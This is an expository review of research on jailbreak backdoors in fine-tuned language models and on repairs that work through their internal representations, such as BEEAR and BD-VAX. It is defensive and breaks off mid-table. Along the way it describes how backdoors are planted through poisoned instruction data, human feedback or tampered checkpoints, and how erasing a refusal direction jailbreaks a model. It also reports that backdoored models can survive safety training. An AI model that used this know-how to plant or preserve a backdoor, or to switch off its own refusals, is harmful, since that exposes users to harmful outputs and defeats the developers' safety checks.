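# Repairing jailbreak backdoors in fine-tuned language models through their internal representations

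## What a jailbreak backdoor is and what a repair must achieve

A jailbreak backdoor is a hidden rule that a language model learns during fine-tuning. The model refuses harmful requests, as its developers intended, unless the prompt contains a secret trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or some other pattern. The rule is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so every copy of the model has it. A repair is a lasting change to the weights that removes the trigger's effect. Since 2024, several research groups have proposed repairs that work through the model's internal representations, the vectors it computes as it turns a prompt into an answer.

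### Refusal and the backdoors that switch it off

Developers first pretrain a chat model on a large body of text, which teaches it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "fine-tuning" for any parameter update that adapts a model to a task, including training only a small add-on called an adapter. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from prompts paired with the desired responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the chat model learns to produce responses that earn a high reward. Safety alignment uses either method to train a model to refuse harmful requests while still helping with others.

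Alignment can fail without any trigger. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, survey studies in which a model stopped refusing harmful requests after a customer fine-tuned it on data that included some harmful examples, and others in which purely benign data weakened refusal. A developer can catch this damage by asking the fine-tuned model harmful questions. A model with a jailbreak backdoor passes the same check because it refuses until the trigger appears.

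In many backdoors, the trigger produces an output, or a kind of output, that the attacker chose in advance, such as gibberish or a negative opinion of a named person. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, distinguish jailbreak backdoors from these because the attacker targets the safety mechanism. Once it is off, the model follows whatever harmful request comes with the trigger. A defender therefore has no telltale string to search for in the outputs, since each triggered answer differs and reads like ordinary compliance. The backdoor also has to work on requests that were not in the poisoned data, which it does not always do. When Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoned only conversations about murder, the trigger worked well on that subject but poorly on others.

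The same breadth makes repair harder. Teaching the model to refuse one reported request may leave the trigger working on every other request. Gao and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning on reported failures has this weakness.

### How backdoors get into a model

Li and colleagues classify attackers by what they can access: the training data, the model's weights, an adapter that other people will download, or a commercial fine-tuning service that accepts uploaded data. Papers most often assume that the attacker can access the training data.

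With instruction data, the attacker adds harmful requests that contain the trigger, paired with compliant answers, and harmful requests without it, paired with refusals, so that the model learns to comply only when the trigger is present. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned examples this takes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones. Whether the backdoor worked depended mostly on the absolute number of poisoned examples and little on their share of the dataset. The same was true of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The backdoored Llama models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and mostly refused those with a similar but wrong trigger.

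The study's headline figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from a different experiment, in which the group pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to write gibberish after a trigger. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens; 100 documents were too few. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the work, describes these as simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours, so the figure is not an estimate of how many poisoned documents a jailbreak backdoor needs.

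An attacker can also plant a backdoor through human feedback. Rando and Tramèr took a public dataset of human preferences, added a trigger to some of the prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected responses. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at spotting harmful responses fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. The chat model was harder to backdoor. In LLaMA-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor survived the full training process only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the data, which Rando and Tramèr think may be impractical.

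Once the backdoor was established, it worked on topics absent from training. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not generalise this way. This seems to conflict with the later result on Llama-3.1, where supervised fine-tuning was enough to make the trigger work on test questions. Several differences between the setups could explain this. For instance, Rando and Tramèr began with pretrained models without safety alignment, whereas Souly and colleagues began with a finished chat model.

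The attacker may also publish a tampered checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes this as its standard case, in which someone uploads a compromised model to a hosting platform and a defender downloads it. The attacker controls the entire training process, and nobody downstream sees the data.

### Why more safety training did not settle the matter

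Aligning the model again may not remove the backdoor. The harmful requests in a clean safety dataset don't contain the trigger, and attackers build the backdoor so that the model still refuses such requests. Training on them therefore produces little error and does little to change the weights behind the triggered behaviour.

*Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) is the usual reference for the experimental evidence. According to Zeng and colleagues, it found that further safety training left the models' backdoors in place and that adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, could even reinforce them. Zeng and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr for the same conclusion, but that study shows that safety training can itself introduce a backdoor when the feedback is poisoned. It did not put the poisoned models through a further round of clean training.

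Souly and colleagues (2025) describe earlier findings on the persistence of backdoors as inconclusive. In one earlier study, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, gibberish backdoors survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In their own tests, a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German faded slowly under continued clean pretraining, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. So clean training can weaken a backdoor, but a defender who does not know the trigger has no direct way to tell whether the backdoor is gone.

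Huang and colleagues note that companies offering fine-tuning as a service do not usually repeat safety alignment after each customer's job, because it is expensive and may undo part of the fine-tuning the customer paid for.

### Hidden states and the refusal direction

Repairs through internal representations start from how a transformer, the standard design of language model, processes a prompt. The model is a stack of layers. After each layer it holds one vector for every token, with thousands of entries in a typical model, and this vector is the token's hidden state. A layer changes the hidden state by adding two contributions to it. The attention block brings in information from the token's context. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) then processes each token's vector separately. For a token at layer $\ell$,

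$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + a_{\ell} + m_{\ell},$$

where $a_{\ell}$ is the output of the attention block and $m_{\ell}$ that of the MLP block. Because each layer adds to a running sum, researchers also call the hidden state the residual stream activation. From the last layer's hidden state the model computes the probabilities of the next token.

Some behaviours seem to correspond to a direction in this space of vectors. To estimate one, researchers run two sets of prompts through the model, say a harmful set $A$ and a harmless set $B$, and subtract the average hidden states:

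$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h_{\ell}(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h_{\ell}(x), \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

The unit vector $\hat{r}$ is the direction, and the product $\hat{r}^{\top}h$ measures how strongly it is present in a given hidden state.

Much of the later work on repairs builds on one use of this formula. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied it to 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed a candidate vector at each layer and at each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, then kept the one that controlled refusal best on held-out prompts while otherwise changing the model least. When they erased this direction from every hidden state, replacing $h$ with $h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h$,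 the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions. They also added $r$ to the hidden states at one layer, which made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga.

Arditi and colleagues also showed that an edit to the weights gives exactly the same result as erasing the direction while the model runs. An attacker can use this edit to jailbreak a model with little compute, though its success depends on the model and the system prompt. On a standard test, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of harmful requests under its default system prompt and 79.9% without it, while the edited Qwen 7B complied with more than 70% either way. The result also matters to defenders because it shows that a small, calculable change to the weights can add or remove a behaviour without retraining.

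Later studies suggest that a single direction does not fully account for refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. A set of directions that together carry the tendency to refuse is called a refusal subspace. Models also appear to represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. In the steering tests of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), pushing harmless instructions along the refusal direction generally caused more refusals than pushing them along a harmfulness direction, which did not always cause refusal.

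Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons, such as danger, missing information or a task beyond the model's abilities. In the open model Gemma-2-9B, the directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusal of both harmful and benign requests. A repair that merely pushes a model towards refusing will probably also make it refuse more benign requests.

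### The right behaviour in four cases

A triggered prompt is a request with the trigger added, and a clean prompt is the same request without it. Either may be harmful or benign, so there are four cases, each with its own metric.

| Request | Prompt | Backdoored model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Clean | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful | Triggered | Complies | Refuses |
| Benign | Clean | Answers normally | Answers as before |
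| Benign | Triggered | Answers normally | Answers as if the trigger were absent |

A repair needs to change only one row, but it is difficult to do this without changing the other three. The last row is the easiest to forget. A model that has learned to refuse whenever the trigger appears looks perfectly repaired on harmful requests, but it also refuses harmless requests that contain the trigger. This matters when the trigger is something people write anyway, such as "current year: 2026", an example from Gao and colleagues.

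Researchers write the goal down in different ways. Zeng and colleagues ask that the repaired model behave identically with and without the trigger, wherever in the prompt the trigger stands. Taken alone, a model that refuses everything would satisfy this condition, and so would one that complies with everything. They therefore add examples of safe behaviour and of ordinary competence that the model must match. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tie the goal to the model the defender already has. If $p_{\theta}$ gives the backdoored model's probabilities for each response, $p_{\theta'}$ those of the repaired model, and $\tau(x)$ is the prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted, they require

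$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x).$$

This covers all four cases. It also carries over any fault in the model's behaviour on clean prompts: if the backdoored model refuses too few harmful requests without the trigger, so will an ideal repair. Gao and colleagues want a repair to break the link between trigger and compliance, preserve performance on benign prompts, and also strengthen refusal of harmful requests whether or not a trigger is present. Two repairs can therefore behave differently on clean harmful prompts and each meet its own standard.

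### What a defender may know

All three groups assume that the defender can read and change the model's weights. Beyond that they grant very different amounts of knowledge.

Zeng and colleagues assume the least about what the defender knows. Their defender does not know whether the model has a backdoor, what the trigger looks like or how the attacker inserted it. The defender does have example prompts with safe, unsafe and useful answers, which show what counts as good and bad behaviour.

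Gao and colleagues assume that a user has reported a single prompt and the unsafe response it produced. The defender cannot tell whether the prompt contains a trigger or the model was just poorly aligned on that subject. The defender also has a small, trusted set of harmful and benign prompts.

Kim and colleagues start after someone has identified the trigger and the rule for inserting it. Their defender can turn any request into a triggered prompt and observe the model's response, but has neither the training data nor a copy of the model from before the attack. This setting depends on successfully recovering the trigger from a suspect model, a problem other researchers have worked on.

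Some defences need the training data. Kim and colleagues describe one that picks out suspected poisoned examples by how unusually fast the model learns them, then trains the model to forget the association. A company that runs its own fine-tuning can do this, but someone who has downloaded a finished checkpoint generally doesn't have the data.

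## Where in the model the backdoor is thought to be

Every repair through internal representations relies on an assumption about where the backdoor is. Researchers have found evidence that it can be a shift that the trigger adds to the hidden states, a mechanism in a few early layers, a small set of features, or a change spread over much of the network. Much of this evidence comes from backdoors that make a model write toxic text, change language or misclassify a sentence, so it may not apply to backdoors that switch off refusal.

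### Reading, causing and removing

Studies of a backdoor's location make three different claims. The first is that a simple rule can tell triggered prompts from clean ones by their hidden states. The second is that a component causes the behaviour, so changing the component changes what the model does. The third, which usually has to be true for a repair to work, is that removing the component removes the behaviour and leaves the rest of the model working.

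Showing that a trigger can be read from a model's hidden states is the easiest kind of evidence to get, but also the weakest. A trigger is text, and any language model represents the text in its prompt, so the hidden states of triggered and clean prompts will differ even in a model without a backdoor.

Removing a component that causes the behaviour may not stop it, because other components may be able to produce it on their own. Removal can also appear to work only because the model can no longer write coherent text.

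### Patching, ablation and sparse autoencoders

Activation patching is a test of cause. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the output of one component from the first run into the second, and measure how the response changes. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, write the effect of a component $c$ as

$$\Delta_c = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde{x},\; a_c(\tilde{x}) \leftarrow a_c(x)\big) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{x}).$$

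Here $x$ is a prompt with the real trigger, $\tilde{x}$ is the same prompt with a fake one, $a_c$ is the component's output, and $y$ is the first token of the response that the real trigger should produce. If $\Delta_c$ is large, the component carries information that makes the triggered response more likely.

In ablation, researchers switch off a component and check whether the trigger still works. They can set the component's output to zero, replace it with its average over many prompts, or undo the changes that fine-tuning made to its weights. Using the average tends to disturb the model less than using zero, because it keeps the component's usual contribution and discards only what is specific to the prompt.

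A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives researchers smaller units to test than whole layers or blocks. It is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_{j} z_j d_j, \qquad z_j \geq 0,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and $d_j$ is that feature's direction in hidden-state space. Most activations are zero for any given token. The dictionary has many more features than the hidden state has entries, which helps to separate concepts that a single entry would mix together.

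With an SAE, researchers can ablate a feature by leaving it out of the sum. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of $d_j$ to the hidden state, which tests whether the feature can produce the behaviour without the trigger. The reconstruction is never exact, so it may break the backdoor even when no feature has been removed. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-switching backdoors, therefore counts an ablation only if the model still changes language on at least half of the triggered prompts after full reconstruction.

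### The drift between clean and triggered prompts

BEEAR is based on the observation that a trigger shifts the hidden states of different prompts in much the same way. Zeng and colleagues examined six backdoored models, each with 7 billion parameters. In five of them, all based on Llama-2, the trigger switched off refusal. In the sixth, based on Mistral-7B, it made the model write unsafe code. The triggers were 2 to 12 tokens long and came at the start or end of the prompt in the Llama models.

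The group recorded hidden states at the 9th of 32 layers for prompts with and without the trigger. They plotted them using principal component analysis, which projects a set of points onto the few directions along which they vary most. In each model, the triggered points lay in a roughly consistent direction from the clean ones. Zeng and colleagues concluded that one vector could approximate the trigger's effect. In symbols, for any prompt $x$,

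$$h_{\ell}(\tau(x)) \approx h_{\ell}(x) + \delta,$$

where $\tau(x)$ is again the prompt with the trigger inserted and the drift $\delta$ is the same for every prompt.

The plots show that the trigger is readable at this layer in these models, but not that the drift causes the loss of refusal, because they were made without adding or removing the drift. Some of the drift may also be unrelated to the backdoor. Adding the same phrase to every prompt could shift an ordinary model's hidden states in a consistent direction too, and the plots include only backdoored models. Projecting the hidden states onto a few directions also hides differences between prompts along all the others.

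In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) came closer to a causal test. They computed the difference between a model's average hidden states on prompts with and without the trigger for one backdoor, then steered models with other backdoors along that direction. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's behaviour. For a jailbreak backdoor, steering against the direction reduced the ASR by 79.8%. Steering along it made the model comply with 89.9% of harmful prompts without the trigger.

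This is good evidence that an average difference can affect refusal, but weaker evidence that the trigger works through the same direction, because compliance is easy to induce in other ways, such as erasing the refusal direction. The average difference also had no effect on triggered prompts in a model whose trigger made it misjudge the sentiment of a sentence.

### Early layers in small models and language-switching models

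The older evidence that backdoors have a compact location comes from small models. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, planted backdoors in toy models with 338,000 parameters and in GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model with 355 million. The trigger made GPT-2 Medium produce toxic text. Because the toy models handled only word lists, the trigger made them switch to negative words instead.

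In the three-layer toy models, replacing the output of any one MLP block with its average eliminated the triggered behaviour. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the effect was only partial. Its backdoor was weak to begin with, at an ASR of 29%. Averaging the output of the MLP block in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the ASR to between 13% and 19%, and averaging those in layers 2 and 3 together lowered it to 12%. Removing the first MLP block brought the ASR to zero, but the model stopped writing coherent language. Blocks after layer 8 made no significant difference.

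Lamparth and Reuel concluded that early MLP blocks and changes to how the model first encodes the trigger's tokens matter most for the backdoor. Another of their experiments suggests that its location is not fixed. They froze one MLP block while fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium on the poisoned data, and the ASR fell to between 12% and 14% whether the block was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. If the early layers were the only place the backdoor could be, freezing a late block should have made little difference. They think that freezing a block changes where fine-tuning can best put the mechanism.

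Lasnier and colleagues found early processing in much larger models. They studied the 1, 8 and 24 billion parameter versions of Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers deliberately planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. For each language, they wrote ten fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens as the real one, so that the presence of Latin alone would not explain any difference.

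Patching showed that the information distinguishing a real trigger from a fake one forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. The components that use it to produce French or German can lie much later. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. The group ranked all heads by their patching effect, once for the trigger and once for ordinary text in the target language. The two top-ten lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language, which is far more than expected by chance. For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the strongest shared heads were in layers 27 and 30, close to the end.

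The trigger therefore seems to reuse parts of the model that normally determine the output language. Ablation only partly supported this. Removing the shared heads made German text much less predictable to the models, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for models trained on so much of it. Even so, some heads that seem important under patching may not be needed.

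Antoun and colleagues summarise a more detailed study by Kulumba and colleagues that traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early attention heads gather the trigger's words into the hidden state of its last token. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language detectors miss, and the last MLP block converts it into a preference for French words. The signal has to pass through a bottleneck at the trigger's last token. Corrupting the whole bottleneck can stop the trigger but can also damage the model's normal abilities.

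### Features that several backdoors share

If different backdoors used the same features, a defender could study a known backdoor and apply the results to an unknown one. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for shared features in six open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoor behaviors included loss of refusal, refusal of benign requests, a password lock, a fixed threatening message, false sentiment labels and harmful advice tied to a country.

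The researchers ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored copy, then used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the features whose average activation differed most. Because the trigger text is present in both runs, this comparison avoids much of the ambiguity in the drift plots. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors (the jailbreak, the password lock and the fixed message). The table shows how steering with each of these five features affected the jailbreak backdoor.

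| Feature | Reduction in ASR on triggered prompts when suppressed | ASR on clean prompts when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98% | 58% |
| F25828 | 89% | 2% |
| F33881 | 98% | 44% |
| F40485 | 16% | 68% |
| F59906 | 56% | 72% |

Suppressing F25828 nearly stopped the backdoor, but amplifying it almost never made the model comply without the trigger. F40485 showed the opposite pattern, so a defender who chose features by how well they induce compliance would have ranked it near the top, even though suppressing it does little to stop the backdoor.

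These are the most direct causal results for a jailbreak backdoor among the location studies, but they have weaknesses. The jailbreak was one of the backdoors used to choose the features, so it was not an independent test. The group judged responses with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and it would probably classify a response garbled by steering as safe. Steering any one of three features reduced the ASR by about 90% or more. The backdoor may depend on all three, or strong enough steering along any of many directions may disrupt it.

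On backdoors not used in the selection, suppressing the best feature reduced the ASR by 81% for the harmful country advice and by 100% for the triggered refusals. The largest reduction was only 42% for a sentiment backdoor that an attacker had inserted by editing weights directly instead of fine-tuning. Suppression had no effect on the password lock, whose trigger restores normal answers.

The features were less useful for detecting the trigger in other backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the jailbreak backdoor's features and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models.

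The group also removed the five shared directions while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on poisoned data. The jailbreak backdoor reached an ASR of only 3%, compared with 95% under ordinary fine-tuning. This supports the idea that the backdoor normally forms in those directions, but removing them during training prevents a backdoor rather than repairing a model that already has one. Finding the directions also required clean models and known triggers, which a defender may not have.

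### Features that detect the trigger without controlling the behaviour

Antoun and colleagues distinguished more sharply between detecting the trigger in a model's activations and finding what causes the backdoor behavior. They trained SAEs on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models and looked for features that respond to the trigger but not to translation requests or ordinary text. Without the translation requests, a feature for "answer in French" would look like a feature for the trigger. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of triggers it detects and has a maximum of 1.

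In layer 15 of the larger model, SAEs trained on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream all produced features that detected the trigger with an F1 of 1. Only the residual-stream features gave much control over the output language. Steering with the best one turned 89% of clean English prompts into French, compared with 2% for attention or MLP features. In one run, ablating the selected residual-stream features reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. One attention feature detected the trigger perfectly, but ablating the features selected in its SAE had no effect.

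Ablating the selected residual features in layer 15 reduced German continuations from 92% to zero, but steering with any single feature in that experiment never produced German. This may be because the model had seen far less German than French in training. Features in the final layer tracked French text, but ablating them did not stop the trigger from switching the model's output language.

These figures are the best results at each place in the model across many SAE settings, so a defender should not expect to match them in one attempt. The most successful SAEs were also trained on extra examples of the trigger. When the group trained SAEs without the trigger, some residual features could still steer English prompts into French or German more than 90% of the time. But reconstruction alone had already reduced the rate of triggered switches to 16% for French and zero for German, so the group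 could not tell from these runs whether removing the features would have removed the backdoor.

### Redundancy across MLP blocks

The main evidence against a compact location comes from experiments on the model's weights. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on poisoned data and then undid parts of the resulting weight changes. The backdoor still worked after they undid all the changes to the attention blocks, but undoing all the changes to the MLP blocks eliminated it.

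Li and Kim had to undo the changes in about 12 consecutive MLP blocks to stop the backdoor, wherever in the model those blocks were. When they also undid the attention changes, four to six blocks were enough. Shuffling the MLP changes between blocks did not stop the backdoor. They conclude that many MLP blocks store the link between trigger and behaviour redundantly and that attention amplifies the signal.

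Li and Kim go further and claim that any single changed block can activate the backdoor. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that undoing the poisoned changes in 12 of the model's 32 blocks was enough to eliminate the behaviour, since the other 20 blocks still had theirs. The safer reading is that the backdoor needs more than one changed block, but not all of them. They report only whether the ablations left the backdoor active or eliminated it, and they do not name the behaviour they used. Elsewhere in the paper, their backdoors steer sentiment, cause refusals or insert malicious code.

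Their repair, BD-VAX, tries to find the responsible weights without knowing the trigger. The defender makes several pairs of copies of the suspect model. Both copies in a pair receive the same clean fine-tuning data, but one also receives examples of a new, artificial backdoor. The difference between their weights, $\Delta_i$ for pair $i$, estimates what learning a backdoor changes. Any backdoor already in the suspect model should largely cancel out. Each pair has a different trigger, behaviour and clean dataset, and the defender scores every channel $j$ (a row or column of weights belonging to one internal unit) by

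$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \Delta_{i,j}\rVert + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\{0, \cos(\Delta_{i,j}, \Delta_{k,j})\}.$$

The left-hand term measures how much the artificial backdoors change the channel, and the right-hand term, weighted by $\lambda$, measures whether they change it in the same direction. With six pairs and full access to a 7-billion-parameter model, Li and Kim reset the 3% of MLP channels with the highest scores. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200 clean examples to restore its fluency.

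The repair reduced the average attack success rate for triggered refusals across five attack methods from 82% to 7% in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, but left it at 26% in the 13-billion-parameter version. A test of the scoring formula casts some doubt on whether all backdoors share a signature. Ranking channels by the size of the change alone left a success rate of 10.3%, compared with 10.7% for the full formula, with slightly lower utility. Ranking them by agreement between the pairs left the rate at 77%.

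A backdoor stored redundantly in many weights can still shift the hidden state in a single direction, because the outputs of MLP blocks add up and a dozen of them can all push the same way. A defender might therefore find one drift vector even though the weights that produce it are spread across much of the network. Blocking that direction in every layer that can write to it should then work better than editing only the layer where it is easiest to see.

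### Feature roles and the attacker's labels

How the attacker labels the poisoned examples may also affect where the backdoor is. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind BEEAR) compares two kinds of attack. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to an example and changes its correct label to the one they want. In a clean-label attack, they add the trigger only to examples that already have the desired label, so every label remains correct.

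The group planted both kinds in Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two of their datasets were for classifying news articles and the sentiment of sentences. The third, LLM-LAT, was a safety-alignment dataset. They ran clean and triggered inputs through clean and poisoned versions of each model and measured $g$, the model's preference for the attacker's label over the correct one. The part of the change that needs both the trigger and the poisoned weights is

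$$I = (g_{\text{poisoned, triggered}} - g_{\text{poisoned, clean}}) - (g_{\text{clean, triggered}} - g_{\text{clean, clean}}),$$

where the first word of each subscript describes the model and the second the input. The second bracket removes the trigger's ordinary effect on a clean model, a correction that the BEEAR drift plots lack. In dirty-label attacks on news classification in the Gemma model, $I$ accounted for at least 86.6% of the total change.

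The group then sorted the SAE features that contributed most to the change into four roles. The table shows the average activation of one example feature from each role in Gemma-2-9B-IT.

| Role | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, triggered input | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
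| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label settings, where they made up 47% of the top features. Mixed features, which are also active in normal use, were the most common in all 27 clean-label settings, making up 46% of the top features. The pattern was the same on the safety dataset. In the Llama model, 27 to 32 of the top 60 features were interaction features under dirty-label attacks, but only 8 to 11 were under clean-label attacks.

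Removing an interaction feature does little harm to normal behaviour, since the feature barely activates without the backdoor. Removing a mixed feature is more likely to cause harm. The group uses this difference to explain why some defences stop dirty-label attacks but fail on clean-label ones. Their comparison of defences should be read with caution, because it lists the same undefended attack success rates for all three models, while other results in the paper give different rates for each model.

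As a causal test, the group reset suspicious features to their values in a model without the backdoor. When the reference was a clean fine-tuned model, the ASR fell to 15.4% or less in every setting. The group chose the features whose activations differed most from normal on the inputs to be protected, rather than choosing them by role. The test therefore supports the claim that SAE features carry the backdoor, but does not show what each role contributes.

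### What carries over to jailbreak backdoors

Only the drift plots and the steering experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues clearly concern a trigger that switches off refusal. LLM-LAT comes close, but Zeng, Niu and colleagues describe their evaluation as focused on classification-style tasks. For the other studies, the argument that a result also applies to jailbreak backdoors depends on how similar the backdoors are.

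The difference between detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour should carry over to jailbreak backdoors, because it does not depend on what the backdoor does. It is also plausible that these backdoors reuse mechanisms the model already has. An aligned chat model can already refuse or comply, so a trigger only needs to switch it from one to the other, much as the Gaperon triggers switch a model between languages it can already write. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work this way. If they do, a repair will have to deal with components that the model also needs for normal refusal, and the backdoor's direction may overlap with the refusal direction.

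The specific layers reported in these studies are a poor guide to where a jailbreak backdoor is. Zeng and colleagues chose to plot layer 9 of 32, which is 28% of the way through the model and close to the range in which the Gaperon triggers form, but they did not show that the effect begins there. Gaperon's developers also planted their triggers during pretraining, whereas jailbreak backdoors usually enter during fine-tuning, which may change different weights.

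The redundancy result is more relevant here because Li and Kim worked with a fine-tuned chat model from the same family as most of the BEEAR models. Their backdoors had to produce something specific, such as a negative opinion or a piece of code, whereas a jailbreak backdoor only has to stop refusal. It might therefore need fewer blocks, since Arditi and colleagues could stop refusal by erasing one direction. Nobody in these studies tested this directly by undoing a jailbreak backdoor's weight changes block by block.

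Planting a jailbreak backdoor by poisoning instruction data is usually a dirty-label attack, because the poisoned examples are labeled with compliance instead of refusal. Interaction features should therefore be prominent and relatively safe to remove. If the trigger worked only by suppressing refusal, suppressed features should dominate instead. In the dirty-label attacks on LLM-LAT, suppressed features made up 9 to 20 of the top 60 features in the Gemma and Llama models, always fewer than the interaction features. This is weak evidence that a safety backdoor also adds its own signal, although a test on open-ended harmful requests could give different proportions.

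## Training against an artificial trigger effect in the hidden states

If a trigger shifts the hidden states of different prompts in much the same way, a defender may be able to repair the model without finding the trigger. The defender can search for a shift that, like the trigger, stops the model from refusing, then add it to the hidden states and train the model to refuse anyway. BEEAR (Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal), which Zeng and colleagues released in June 2024, does this for jailbreak backdoors. Two related methods, targeted latent adversarial training and Latent Instruction Representation Alignment, imitate the trigger's effect in other ways and require different knowledge from the defender.

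### How BEEAR works

A defender who doesn't know a trigger's length or position has too many possible token strings to try. Hidden states are easier to search because their entries vary continuously. The defender can start with a shift of zero in the hidden states and improve it in small steps by gradient descent, the same method that trains the model's weights.

BEEAR alternates between an inner step, which looks for the shift, and an outer step, which changes the weights. In the inner step, the defender keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and looks for a single perturbation $\delta$ that works on $N$ harmful prompts at once. Let $F_{\theta}(x;\delta)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$ after the defender adds $\delta$ to the hidden states at one chosen layer. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model gives a particular response a high probability. The best perturbation is

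$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_{\theta}(x_i;\delta),\, y_i^{h}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F_{\theta}(x_i;\delta),\, y_i^{s}\big)\Big],$$

where $y_i^{h}$ is the unwanted response to prompt $x_i$ and $y_i^{s}$ is the safe one. Minimising this pulls the model towards complying and pushes it away from refusing.

In the outer step, the defender holds $\delta^{*}$ fixed and updates the weights:

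$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_{\theta}(x_i;\delta^{*}),\, y_i^{s}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_{\theta}(u_j),\, v_j\big).$$

The left-hand term trains the model to refuse harmful prompts despite the perturbation. The right-hand term trains it to keep giving good answers $v_j$ to $M$ ordinary prompts $u_j$, with no perturbation applied.

The updated model may still be vulnerable to some other perturbation, so the defender starts a new search from zero and repeats both steps. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR), so Zeng and colleagues stopped when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, levelled off.

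The method needs three datasets. For jailbreak backdoors, the group used the following.

| Dataset | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
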